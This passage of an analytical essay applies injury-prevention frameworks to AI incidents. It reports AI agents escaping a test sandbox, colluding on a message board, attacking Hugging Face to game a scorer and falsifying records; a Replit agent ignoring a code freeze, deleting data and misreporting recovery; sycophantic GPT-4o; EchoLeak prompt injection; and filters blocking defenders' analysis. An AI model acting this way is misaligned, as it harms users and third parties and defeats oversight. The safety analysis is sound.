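*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent's "blast radius" as everything that one mistake can reach before somebody has to authorise more. A warning in the prompt doesn't shrink it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that withholding a credential should keep working as models improve, because even a very capable agent cannot misuse a credential that doesn't exist. That is true of that credential, but the agent may find another route, such as a service it can access that issues new credentials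 or deletes things on request.

Haddon's ten strategies translate quite easily:

| Haddon's strategy | Applied to an AI agent's authority |
|---|---|
| 1. Prevent the creation of the hazard | Do not create an account that can delete live data |
| 2. Reduce the amount of it | Lower the spending limit |
| 3. Prevent its release | Require a second person's approval for irreversible commands |
| 4. Change how fast or where it is released | Limit the number of deletions per hour |
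| 5. Separate it in time or space | Keep test and live systems in different accounts |
| 6. Put a barrier in between | Run the AI agent on an isolated machine |
| 7. Change its basic qualities | Make every deletion reversible for a month |
| 8. Make what needs protection more resistant | Keep several copies of the data |
| 9. Begin to counter the damage | Revoke the AI agent's credentials |
| 10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate | Restore the data and compensate those who lost out |

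For money, authority is almost as easy to measure as energy. The most an AI agent can spend before someone stops it is

*L* = *a* × *r* × *t*

where *a* is the limit on each purchase, *r* is the number of purchases it can make per hour and *t* is the number of hours until someone intervenes. With a $50 limit, ten purchases an hour and an eight-hour night, the loss cannot exceed $4,000. The owner can compare that with what the business can afford to lose, which works like the body's tolerance in Vision Zero, except that it varies from one business to another.

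Other kinds of authority have no such unit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a deployer can limit authority: the tools an AI agent can see, whether the current step needs them, the details of each call (such as the recipient or amount), the data that comes back, and the authority the agent can pass on to another AI agent. There are no agreed criteria for judging the result. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes an experiment that scores the privilege of tools out of ten. Some tools that write data score 3 or 4, while one that changes records across all of a company's directories scores 9. These scores can rank tools but can't be added together, so three tools that score 3 are not equivalent to one that scores 9.

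*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that permissions can also be harmless separately and dangerous together. An AI agent that cannot read confidential files might still be able to approve somebody else's request to read them. The number of combinations grows quickly. An AI agent with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, so one with 20 tools has 190, not counting longer sequences.

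An AI agent also needs authority to be useful, just as a car has to move. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites one organisation that found narrow permissions left AI agents working from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. Most organisations could probably remove a lot of authority before facing that trade-off. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another analysis that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privileges than they needed.

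*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of limiting AI agents' authority. Developers should tie permissions to the current task, deployers should decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud companies should provide isolated environments.

### No speed limit for conversation

A chatbot that only talks can still do harm, and authority doesn't explain how. Its words could be the injury agent, but a sentence that is harmless to one person may feed another's delusion. Time spent talking is easier to measure. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* mentions surveys that suggest a link between heavier use and poorer mental health, but people who are already unwell may also use chatbots more.

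The same article describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, usually without a single tipping point. Some people lose sleep or withdraw from others even though the chatbot has written nothing obviously unsafe. De Haven could estimate the force on a falling body from its speed and stopping distance. Nobody can calculate the equivalent from a transcript, so chatbots have no counterpart to the 30 km/h limit for streets with pedestrians. A developer may still limit the length of conversations, but it will have to guess what the limit should be.

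The matrix is still usable because it requires phases and factors but not a unit of harm. If a chatbot gives wrong advice about a medicine, the event starts when the user takes the medicine. If a user's mental health declines slowly, the analyst has to choose a starting point, perhaps the first message that shows signs of a crisis, and accept that the event may last for weeks.

### What other schemes catch

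The matrix is weak at describing what kind of mistake a model made. Ezell and colleagues do this better by sorting causes into system factors, such as training and the scaffold; contextual factors, meaning the task, tools and information; and cognitive errors, meaning failures to observe, understand, decide or act. The term "cognitive error" describes behaviour without implying a human-like mind.

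Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The model may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The matrix would put both failures in the same cell, although they call for different training. Their paper also lists the evidence an investigator would need, including activity logs, the model's written reasoning and a record of changes to Copilot's defences. But its categories explain how an incident came about, so backups and compensation have no obvious place in them.

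Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is better at finding harm that comes from interactions. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe its four steps:

1. Identify the losses that matter to people and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback they get.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe, for instance if it comes too late or not at all.
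4. Work out what circumstances could produce that unsafe action.

Doshi and colleagues adapt the method to an AI agent that manages a calendar using tools that list events, change events and send email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Every tool worked properly and there was no attacker. Someone filling in a matrix one cell at a time could easily miss this risk, because it comes from combining the ability to read private events with the ability to write to other people.

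With STPA, the analysts derive a rule from the user's interest in privacy: no email may contain details private to people other than its recipient. Software outside the model checks each call before it goes through. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, using a program that searched possible sequences of actions up to a certain length. The program found leaks only when the rules were absent. The researchers had not yet built a system to enforce such rules in real products.

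STPA takes more work than a matrix and requires a detailed description of the system. It also focuses on preventing the loss, so analysts can more easily forget rescue and repair. Rismani and colleagues tried it on three AI systems, including one for predicting sepsis in premature babies, and needed only a few adaptations. This shows that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but not how much harm it prevents. But STPA's supporters have a fair complaint about the matrix. Dobbe, following Leveson, argues that explaining accidents as chains of events tends to hide systemic causes, and a matrix divided into before, during and after may hide them too. For example, the same commercial pressure can lead a company to grant too much access, ignore an alarm and neglect its backups.

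Other measures lie outside the deployment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, take AI capabilities as given and ask how society can reduce the damage. Suppose criminals use a model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving them access. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen information is less useful (remedy).

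The scheme of avoidance, defence and remedy roughly matches Haddon's three phases, but it includes people who have never deployed an AI system, such as election officials who may have to rerun a vote. A matrix drawn around one deployment could leave them out.

Bernardi and colleagues omit the model column because they expect models to become harder to control as training gets cheaper and more organisations can afford it. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later one company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The falling cost is a good reason not to rely only on developers, but a weak reason for a deployer to ignore the choice of model. The alternatives are not well proven either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build society's resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

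### Where the road comparison breaks down

Many AI safeguards, unlike guard rails, face attackers who study them for gaps. If a filter stops 99% of malicious instructions, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better. MIT's *Incident timeline* shows the share of intentionally caused incidents rising every year from 2021 to 2025. The matrix can include attackers, as its use for subway bombings shows, but an AI safeguard's past success rate predicts its future performance less reliably than a road barrier's does. Removing an AI system's unnecessary authority is more dependable than filtering, because it limits the damage even when an attack gets past the filter.

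Many deployments also share one model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious incident this year. If the risks are independent, about ten companies will have one. But if the whole risk comes from a 1% chance that their shared model has a flaw that will affect them all, there will probably be no incidents, with a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is ten in both cases, but a year without incidents is much less reassuring in the second. A matrix for a single company would not show this, so someone also has to assess the risk across all the deployments of a model.

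Finally, a developer can change a model in all those places at once. Safer car designs spread slowly, as people replace their cars. A model update can fix a fault much faster, but it can introduce a new one just as fast, as OpenAI's change to GPT-4o did. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) proposes recalls for companion chatbots, like those for cars and medicines. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact version of the model, because investigators may otherwise be unable to tell whether two incidents involved the same one. Deployers have to review the model column after every update, whereas a backup under a separate account protects the data whichever version is running.

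## What does the matrix show in three AI incidents?

Companies rarely publish enough about an AI incident to fill the matrix's twelve cells. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 come closer than most, because the companies or customers involved described people's decisions as well as the model's behaviour. Each cell in the tables below lists what contributed to the harm or affected the repair. "Not reported" means that the main public accounts don't cover that point.

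### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for it on Replit, a service where users describe the software they want and an AI agent writes and runs it. People call this "vibe coding". TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's website advertised "the safest place for vibe coding".

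Lemkin wanted a code freeze, which is meant to prevent any changes to live systems (Fortune, 2025). Software teams usually enforce a freeze by removing people's permission to make changes. Lemkin could only type the freeze as an instruction to the AI agent, which kept breaking it. The AI Incident Database quotes his conclusion that "There is no way to enforce a code freeze" on services like the one he used.

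On 17 July the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It says the agent "panicked" when some database queries came back empty, and ran destructive commands. Wang and colleagues, who later reconstructed the incident, assumed that the agent had run routine software tests that wiped the data. Nobody has settled which version is right, but both depend on the agent's development work and the live site sharing one database, a set-up SaaStr admits it had never imagined.

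The agent then reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could restore it. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote on 18 July, in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

SaaStr calls the false report a deception, though it puts "lied" in quotation marks. It also mentions a more mundane explanation: the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A model that lacks this information may make up an answer. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a record with AI-generated text, still repeats the error by referring to "permanent data loss".

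Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Within days Replit began to give each app separate databases for development and live use. It also gave the agent access to the documentation, improved the restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything.

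| Phase | Model | User and others affected | Technical environment | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Ignored instructions to change nothing. Not reported: which model it was and how its developer had trained it | Lemkin relied on typed instructions and did not know about the shared database | One database for development and live use; no means of enforcing a freeze | Replit made this set-up the default for customers who might not be programmers |
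| Event | Ran a destructive action on live data | Not reported: whether Lemkin could have interrupted it | Nothing blocked the deletion | Not reported: whether Replit's staff received any alert |
| Post-event | Said wrongly that recovery was impossible | Lemkin found that the rollback worked | Rollback worked, but the agent could not read the documentation about it | Replit offered a refund and changed its service |

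The surest way to prevent the deletion was to keep the live database separate, a measure that belongs in the matrix under the technical environment before the event. It would have protected the data whether the agent panicked or ran a routine test, and Lemkin would not have needed to know anything about databases. SaaStr agrees that it would have prevented the deletion, and the controlled reconstruction by Wang and colleagues supports the view that the shared database was a cause. Replit could also make the change for all its customers at once.

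A more obedient model would also have helped, but Lemkin had already tried telling it to obey. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, although his original complaint used that number for unrequested changes in general. Replit's new planning mode doesn't fully solve this problem either because, as SaaStr points out, it lets a customer talk safely during a freeze but does not enforce the freeze.

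The incident ended fairly well because the data could be rolled back. But a customer might ask the agent whether a rollback was possible, and one who believed a false answer could have lost recoverable data permanently. That answer could have done as much damage as the deletion. A restore button that works without the agent removes this danger.

According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, its agent can now read a copy of the live data but cannot directly change the original. If the agent removes a table during development, though, the same change can reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that might destroy data and waits for approval, so this last protection relies on the user reading the warning. Some older apps may also still have a single database.

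### The flattering GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Ezell and colleagues use this update as an example of a cause within the model. OpenAI's own accounts support this, but in them OpenAI also describes a series of decisions that had nothing to do with the network itself.

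OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

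A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward for a response is

*R* = (1 − *w*)*p* + *wf*

where *p* is its score on the main signal, *f* is its score on user feedback and *w* is the weight of the feedback. An honest response scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on feedback, while a flattering one scores 4 and 9. With a feedback weight of 0.2, the honest response wins by 6.6 to 5.0. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering one wins by 6.5 to 6.0. The order changes at a weight of about 0.43, so a small adjustment near that point would reverse what the model learns to prefer. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts do not give the real weights.

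OpenAI then tested the new version. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

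The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In the meantime, the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, some of which celebrated hunger. That user was only testing the model. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an estimate of how many people were harmed.

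| Phase | Model | User and others affected | Technical environment | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Learned to favour agreeable responses | Users' ratings rewarded agreement; people in the trial liked the new version | ChatGPT's memory feature made flattery worse in some cases | No release test for sycophancy; managers put favourable numbers above testers' doubts |
| Event | Flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive acts | Had no advance notice of the change. Not reported: how many followed bad advice | Update reached everyone in two days; a new system prompt reduced the flattery | Staff watched early use over the weekend and restored the old version |
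| Post-event | Previous version back in use | Not reported: any attempt to find or help people who had come to harm | Not reported: any tool for tracing harmful conversations | OpenAI published two accounts and promised new tests |

The disposition came from training, so a developer could remove it only by changing the model. But OpenAI thought its combination of rewards was an improvement, and it needed a test to find out that it was wrong. The release process was therefore the best place to prevent this incident. If OpenAI had required the model to pass a sycophancy test before launch, it could have kept the flawed version from the public. OpenAI has since promised such a test. It also says it will treat problems like deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when they are hard to measure.

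A test like this protects people only against faults someone thought to look for. OpenAI concedes that its evaluations won't catch everything. A slower release would offer some protection against unexpected faults, since one that reaches 1% of 500 million people affects five million.

However, OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group and drawn the wrong conclusion. The trial and the new reward signal both counted thumbs-up ratings and similar signs of approval, so if people enjoy flattery, it will raise both measures. The trial looked like an independent check on the training but shared its main weakness. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI admits it focused too much on short-term feedback and says it plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

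The last row of the table is nearly empty. OpenAI could withdraw the model, but that couldn't undo any bad decisions it had already persuaded people to make. In its accounts, OpenAI explains how it will avoid a repeat but doesn't mention people who may already have acted on the model's advice. Harm from a chatbot is hard to trace, which makes this gap understandable but also means that nobody can say how serious the incident was.

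### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an AI agent must exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents on machines without direct internet access and turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best.

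Most of the trouble came from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, though agents using its public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
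| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy activity by agents knocks out a shared internal service. OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of it, rebuilds it and resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
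| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It stops the tests, informs Hugging Face and tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the experimental model |

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to each other, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets.

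#### Impossible tasks

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47). Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. These figures fit OpenAI's explanation that agents rarely gave up and that they tried riskier methods as they went on, but the figures don't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack.

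It is less clear why the agents attacked. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that most of them were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had quickly found a way to produce correct flags by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags as well. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a company for information that could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

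Training had encouraged this sort of behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the experimental model's training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by tampering with their surroundings. Such attempts had become more common during one training run. But the agents did not all behave alike. One described the attack in its reasoning as "clearly unethical. We won't." Another hesitated to harm a real company until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust such instructions and to reward them for stopping when a task is broken.

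#### Missing safeguards

OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI says the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a separate experiment after the incident, OpenAI added the software and system prompt from its commercial products, and the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

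These results suggest that the surroundings mattered a great deal, but OpenAI produced the results itself and already knew what to look for. METR did not check OpenAI's claims or its planned remedies. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the on-call staff received one and let the test continue.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security signals. It tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. The filters delayed Hugging Face's response, though they may well prevent attacks elsewhere.

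The test in this case had no ordinary user, so the matrix's second column is for Hugging Face and its customers instead. The event is the break-in of 11–13 July.

| Phase | Model | Hugging Face and its customers | Technical environment at OpenAI | Organisation (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating; agents seldom gave up | Some customers' credentials were publicly exposed; data-processing software had flaws | Supposedly separate agents shared a service; usual safeguards were off; no monitoring of reasoning | Some tasks were probably impossible; warnings in May and June did not stop the work; tests resumed on 7 July |
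| Event | Agents pooled their discoveries and urged each other on; some refused | Hugging Face detected the attack and contained it | No reported alert until 19 July | Not reported: who, if anyone, was supervising the runs |
| Post-event | Some agents had tried to falsify records of their actions | Replaced credentials and rebuilt machines; filters on commercial models blocked the analysis | OpenAI removed the shared service and blocked ExploitGym | Took nine days to connect its agents with the attack; then wrote clearer rules for stopping runs |

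OpenAI had tested its isolation before the incident, but the agents got through by finding flaws that nobody knew about. Replit's agent did not need to defeat a barrier, whereas these agents spent days looking for a way through. Better isolation seems the obvious remedy, and the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws the same lesson, arguing that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy but that the basic defences against it are old. More layers would have been harder to get through, though nobody could be certain that they would hold.

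Stopping the tests would have been more reliable, because OpenAI didn't need to know which flaw the agents would exploit next. It could have halted them on 27 June, or kept them off after 5 July until someone had explained what the agents were doing. No customers were waiting for the results, so a false alarm would have wasted only research time.

The decision was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about suspicious activity may not have seemed alarming. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board, although other staff had seen it in May and June. The company has now specified which teams must respond to such signs and who can stop a run. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

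That rule still depends on tired people making an unwelcome decision. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for the worst cases, which would make the rule a more passive measure in Haddon's sense. A pause would also have left the model's tendency to cheat intact, so OpenAI might have run into the same problem a few weeks later unless it changed the training or the test before restarting.

### What a single cause would hide

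Each incident has an obvious short explanation, and none of these explanations is false.

| | Replit | GPT-4o | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | The agent disobeyed | Training produced a flatterer | The agents escaped |
| Surest prevention | Separate databases | A release test for sycophancy | Stopping the tests after the early warnings |
| What limited the damage | The rollback | A new system prompt, then the old model | Hugging Face's own detection |
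| Largest gap in the record | The model and its training | Harm to users | Supervision of the runs |

The short explanations leave out the people who noticed something beforehand. Lemkin went back to work on 17 July "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes", he wrote in a post included in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o, and its staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the attack. The work continued in all these cases, which is a strong argument for giving someone the authority to stop it.

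The case for a stricter rule is slightly weaker than it looks, because investigators search for missed warnings only after something has gone wrong. Companies don't publish lists of odd impressions and puzzling alerts that led to nothing, so nobody can tell how many harmless projects a stricter rule would have interrupted.

The three best preventions all belong to the first row. This seems to contradict the experience of road safety, where protection during the crash saved most of the lives in Kahane's count. The difference comes partly from hindsight. Someone who knows that an agent deleted a particular database can easily name the measure that would have stopped it, but carmakers have no such knowledge about a particular car. A company preparing for an incident it cannot foresee should probably value backups and quick detection more than this comparison suggests.

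The matrix also shows that the model contributed to each incident. A more obedient agent would have left Lemkin's data alone, different rewards would have produced less flattery, and Hugging Face would have had no intrusion if all the agents had refused as some did. The Replit table has the least information about the model, probably because a customer and a platform wrote the accounts, and neither had trained it. OpenAI trained the models in the other two cases and could describe the training in detail. The number of entries in each column therefore partly reflects who published an account.

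Companies also decide what to disclose about themselves. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and saw more than a thousand agent transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These investigations might fill some of the cells that companies have left blank.

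Even a full table would not show how much each cell mattered. The only figure here close to an effect size is OpenAI's hundredfold reduction, which came from an experiment with one test. It can't be compared with the value of a better stop rule, because the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of dangerous runs and staff stop 40% of the runs it reports. Together they stop 38%. A perfect monitor would raise that to only 40%, while staff who always acted would raise it to 95%. The matrix puts monitoring and authority in separate cells and doesn't show this dependence.

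The choice of event can also change where entries go in the matrix. If the event in the third case were the agents' takeover of OpenAI's shared service in late June, the decision to resume testing on 7 July would be a failure of recovery instead of prevention. Hugging Face could also draw up its own matrix, with OpenAI's agents as the outside threat and its own software as the technical environment. That matrix would lead to different repairs, which Hugging Face could make without waiting for OpenAI to train a better model.

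## What do incident records say about the model's share?

A matrix can show that the model, the user and their surroundings all contributed to one incident. To find out how often the model is the main cause, researchers need many incidents and a rule for coding them. Most draw on three public collections that depend largely on news reports: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The published shares for the model, or for something close to it, range from 15% to 68%.

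### Six mechanisms of harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), derives six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Mechanism | Does someone intend harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | An app made for producing fake nude images of real people |
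| AI misuse | Yes | Forum users who made hateful recordings in celebrities' voices with a speech generator |
| Attack on an AI system | Yes | Prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
| AI failure | No | An Arkansas program that miscalculated home care for more than 19% of the disabled people on a state scheme |
| Failure of human oversight | No | Reviewers who upheld over half of the cheating alerts from software that had flagged 97% of recorded English tests |
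| Integration harm | No | A Starbucks scheduling tool that saved money by giving staff erratic hours |

Hoffmann then applied the list to a random sample of 200 incidents, allowing more than one mechanism for each. AI failure was the most common mechanism and contributed to 89 incidents. In 48 incidents, almost a quarter of the sample, Hoffmann could not tell whether a developer had built a harmful system or a user had misused an ordinary one, because outsiders seldom know which model is involved. That distinction matters for deciding who should act. Hoffmann also gives no measure of how well different coders would agree.

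An AI failure isn't necessarily a failure of the model. Hoffmann's category covers any error, malfunction or bias in the system, and the Arkansas errors were in how the software handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Integration harm can occur even when everything works. After Chicago's police adopted a gunfire detector, their callouts to suspected gunfire doubled to about 70 a day and they took longer to reach people who had called 911, which might have happened even with a perfect detector.

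MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to attribute every incident in the same database to a human, an AI or another entity. The share attributed to humans rose each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving an AI's lack of capability or robustness fell. Models may well have become more reliable, but the mix of incidents also changed. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reports, and a human is nearly always responsible for a deepfake scam. MIT says the classifier agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and advises treating the trends as indicative.

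The tracker also lists almost all incidents as occurring after deployment. That is when the harm happened, but the cause may be older. GPT-4o, for example, learned to flatter people during training, before its public release.

### Two studies with opposite answers

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and classified each by a single main failure.

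| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation and context | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, seem to find the reverse. They collected 9,001 incidents and focused on 1,901 that involved companies registered with the US securities regulator. They mainly wanted to see whether these companies had warned investors about such risks, but they also coded where each harm first arose. They left out seven incidents and placed 1,107 (58%) of the rest in the AI system's capabilities, 472 (25%) in people's interaction with it, and 315 (17%) in wider systems such as labour markets.

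The two studies use different samples and different rules for classifying incidents. In 2023 My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat, discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues count this towards the 59% because they class it as a violation of contextual norms, meaning that a company deployed a system where it did not meet people's expectations of safety. Allmendinger and colleagues define "capability" to cover harm in "the system's own outputs or behaviour", which would probably include My AI's replies. Both classifications are defensible, but only the second makes the incident look like a problem with the AI.

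The "capability" category also covers much more than the model. Allmendinger and colleagues applied it to an incident in which an Amazon warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital. The fault could have been in the robot's hardware or in how the warehouse stored the cans.

Both teams measured coder agreement on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two members of Jiao's team coded a sample of 150 incidents and reached 0.67 for the type of failure. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only above 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. The two coders disagreed most about whether a case violated contextual norms or broke regulations, and whether a use was improper or malicious. Each of these pairs falls within one row of the table, so the four totals may be more reliable than the score suggests.

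Allmendinger and colleagues used two Claude models to label incidents, and the models' agreement on where the harm arose was 0.73 to 0.80. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because two models from one company might share the same mistakes. However, the main Claude model's agreement with a human on 100 incidents was 0.92 across all the labels combined.

### How the sample changes the answer

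Misuse makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with company filings. Matching required knowing which company was involved, and 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents had no named company. The researchers also had to leave out private companies such as OpenAI.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Under their rules, a working system that someone turns against a victim belongs to human interaction, so suppose that no misuse incident counts as capability. The 58% must then come entirely from the other 92% of the sample, where capability's share is 0.58 / 0.92, or about 63%. If misuse made up 43% of the sample and the remaining incidents kept the same mix, capability's share would be

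0.57 × 0.63 ≈ 0.36

The share drops from 58% to 36% even though no incidents were recoded. If a tenth of misuse incidents counted as capability, the share would be about 40%. The true share for the full collection could be lower still, because the smaller sample also overrepresents failures and limitations of AI systems, which make up 30% of the sample but 13% of all incidents.

The full collection is not a neutral standard either, because about two-thirds of it comes from the OECD's monitor, which groups news reports. Its mix therefore depends on what editors consider news.

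### Blaming the AI agent

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,593 failures of AI agents and attributed 889 to the agent, 668 to outside causes and 36 to both. The failures are mostly technical faults, and many would not qualify as AI incidents because they harmed nobody.

They give the example of a failed tool call. If the AI agent made up a wrong setting, the fault is the agent's. If the request was valid but the service was down, the cause lies outside the agent. If the service sent back a garbled reply and the agent did not check it, both contributed.

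The AI agent's share of failures depends on who described them. The agent accounts for 68% of the records from research papers (271 of 397) and 52% of those from GitHub (618 of 1,196), where programmers report and fix bugs. Researchers often study how AI agents plan and reason, while programmers report whatever stops their software from working. Failures of outside tools and services account for 26% of the GitHub records but only 3% of those from papers.

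Li and colleagues advise against comparing the 68% and the 52% directly, because a language model assigned some of the labels for the papers. Two people who checked samples agreed fairly well on the source of failures, with agreement scores of 0.79 for papers and 0.71 for GitHub. Neither percentage is the model's share, because an AI agent also includes its scaffold.

The repairs are more informative. Li and colleagues inspected 50 GitHub failures from the most common group, in which an agent was carrying out an action, and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of the 17 had causes outside the agent, and programmers fixed all ten outside it. Of the seven attributed to the agent, they fixed four in the agent itself and three by changing the configuration, framework or documentation. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates Haddon's point that the cause of a harm need not determine where to act.

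### The nearest cause

When several failures contributed to an incident, Jiao and colleagues recorded the "most proximal" one, meaning the closest to the harm. Coders following this rule record whatever failed last, which is also the flaw in the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes.

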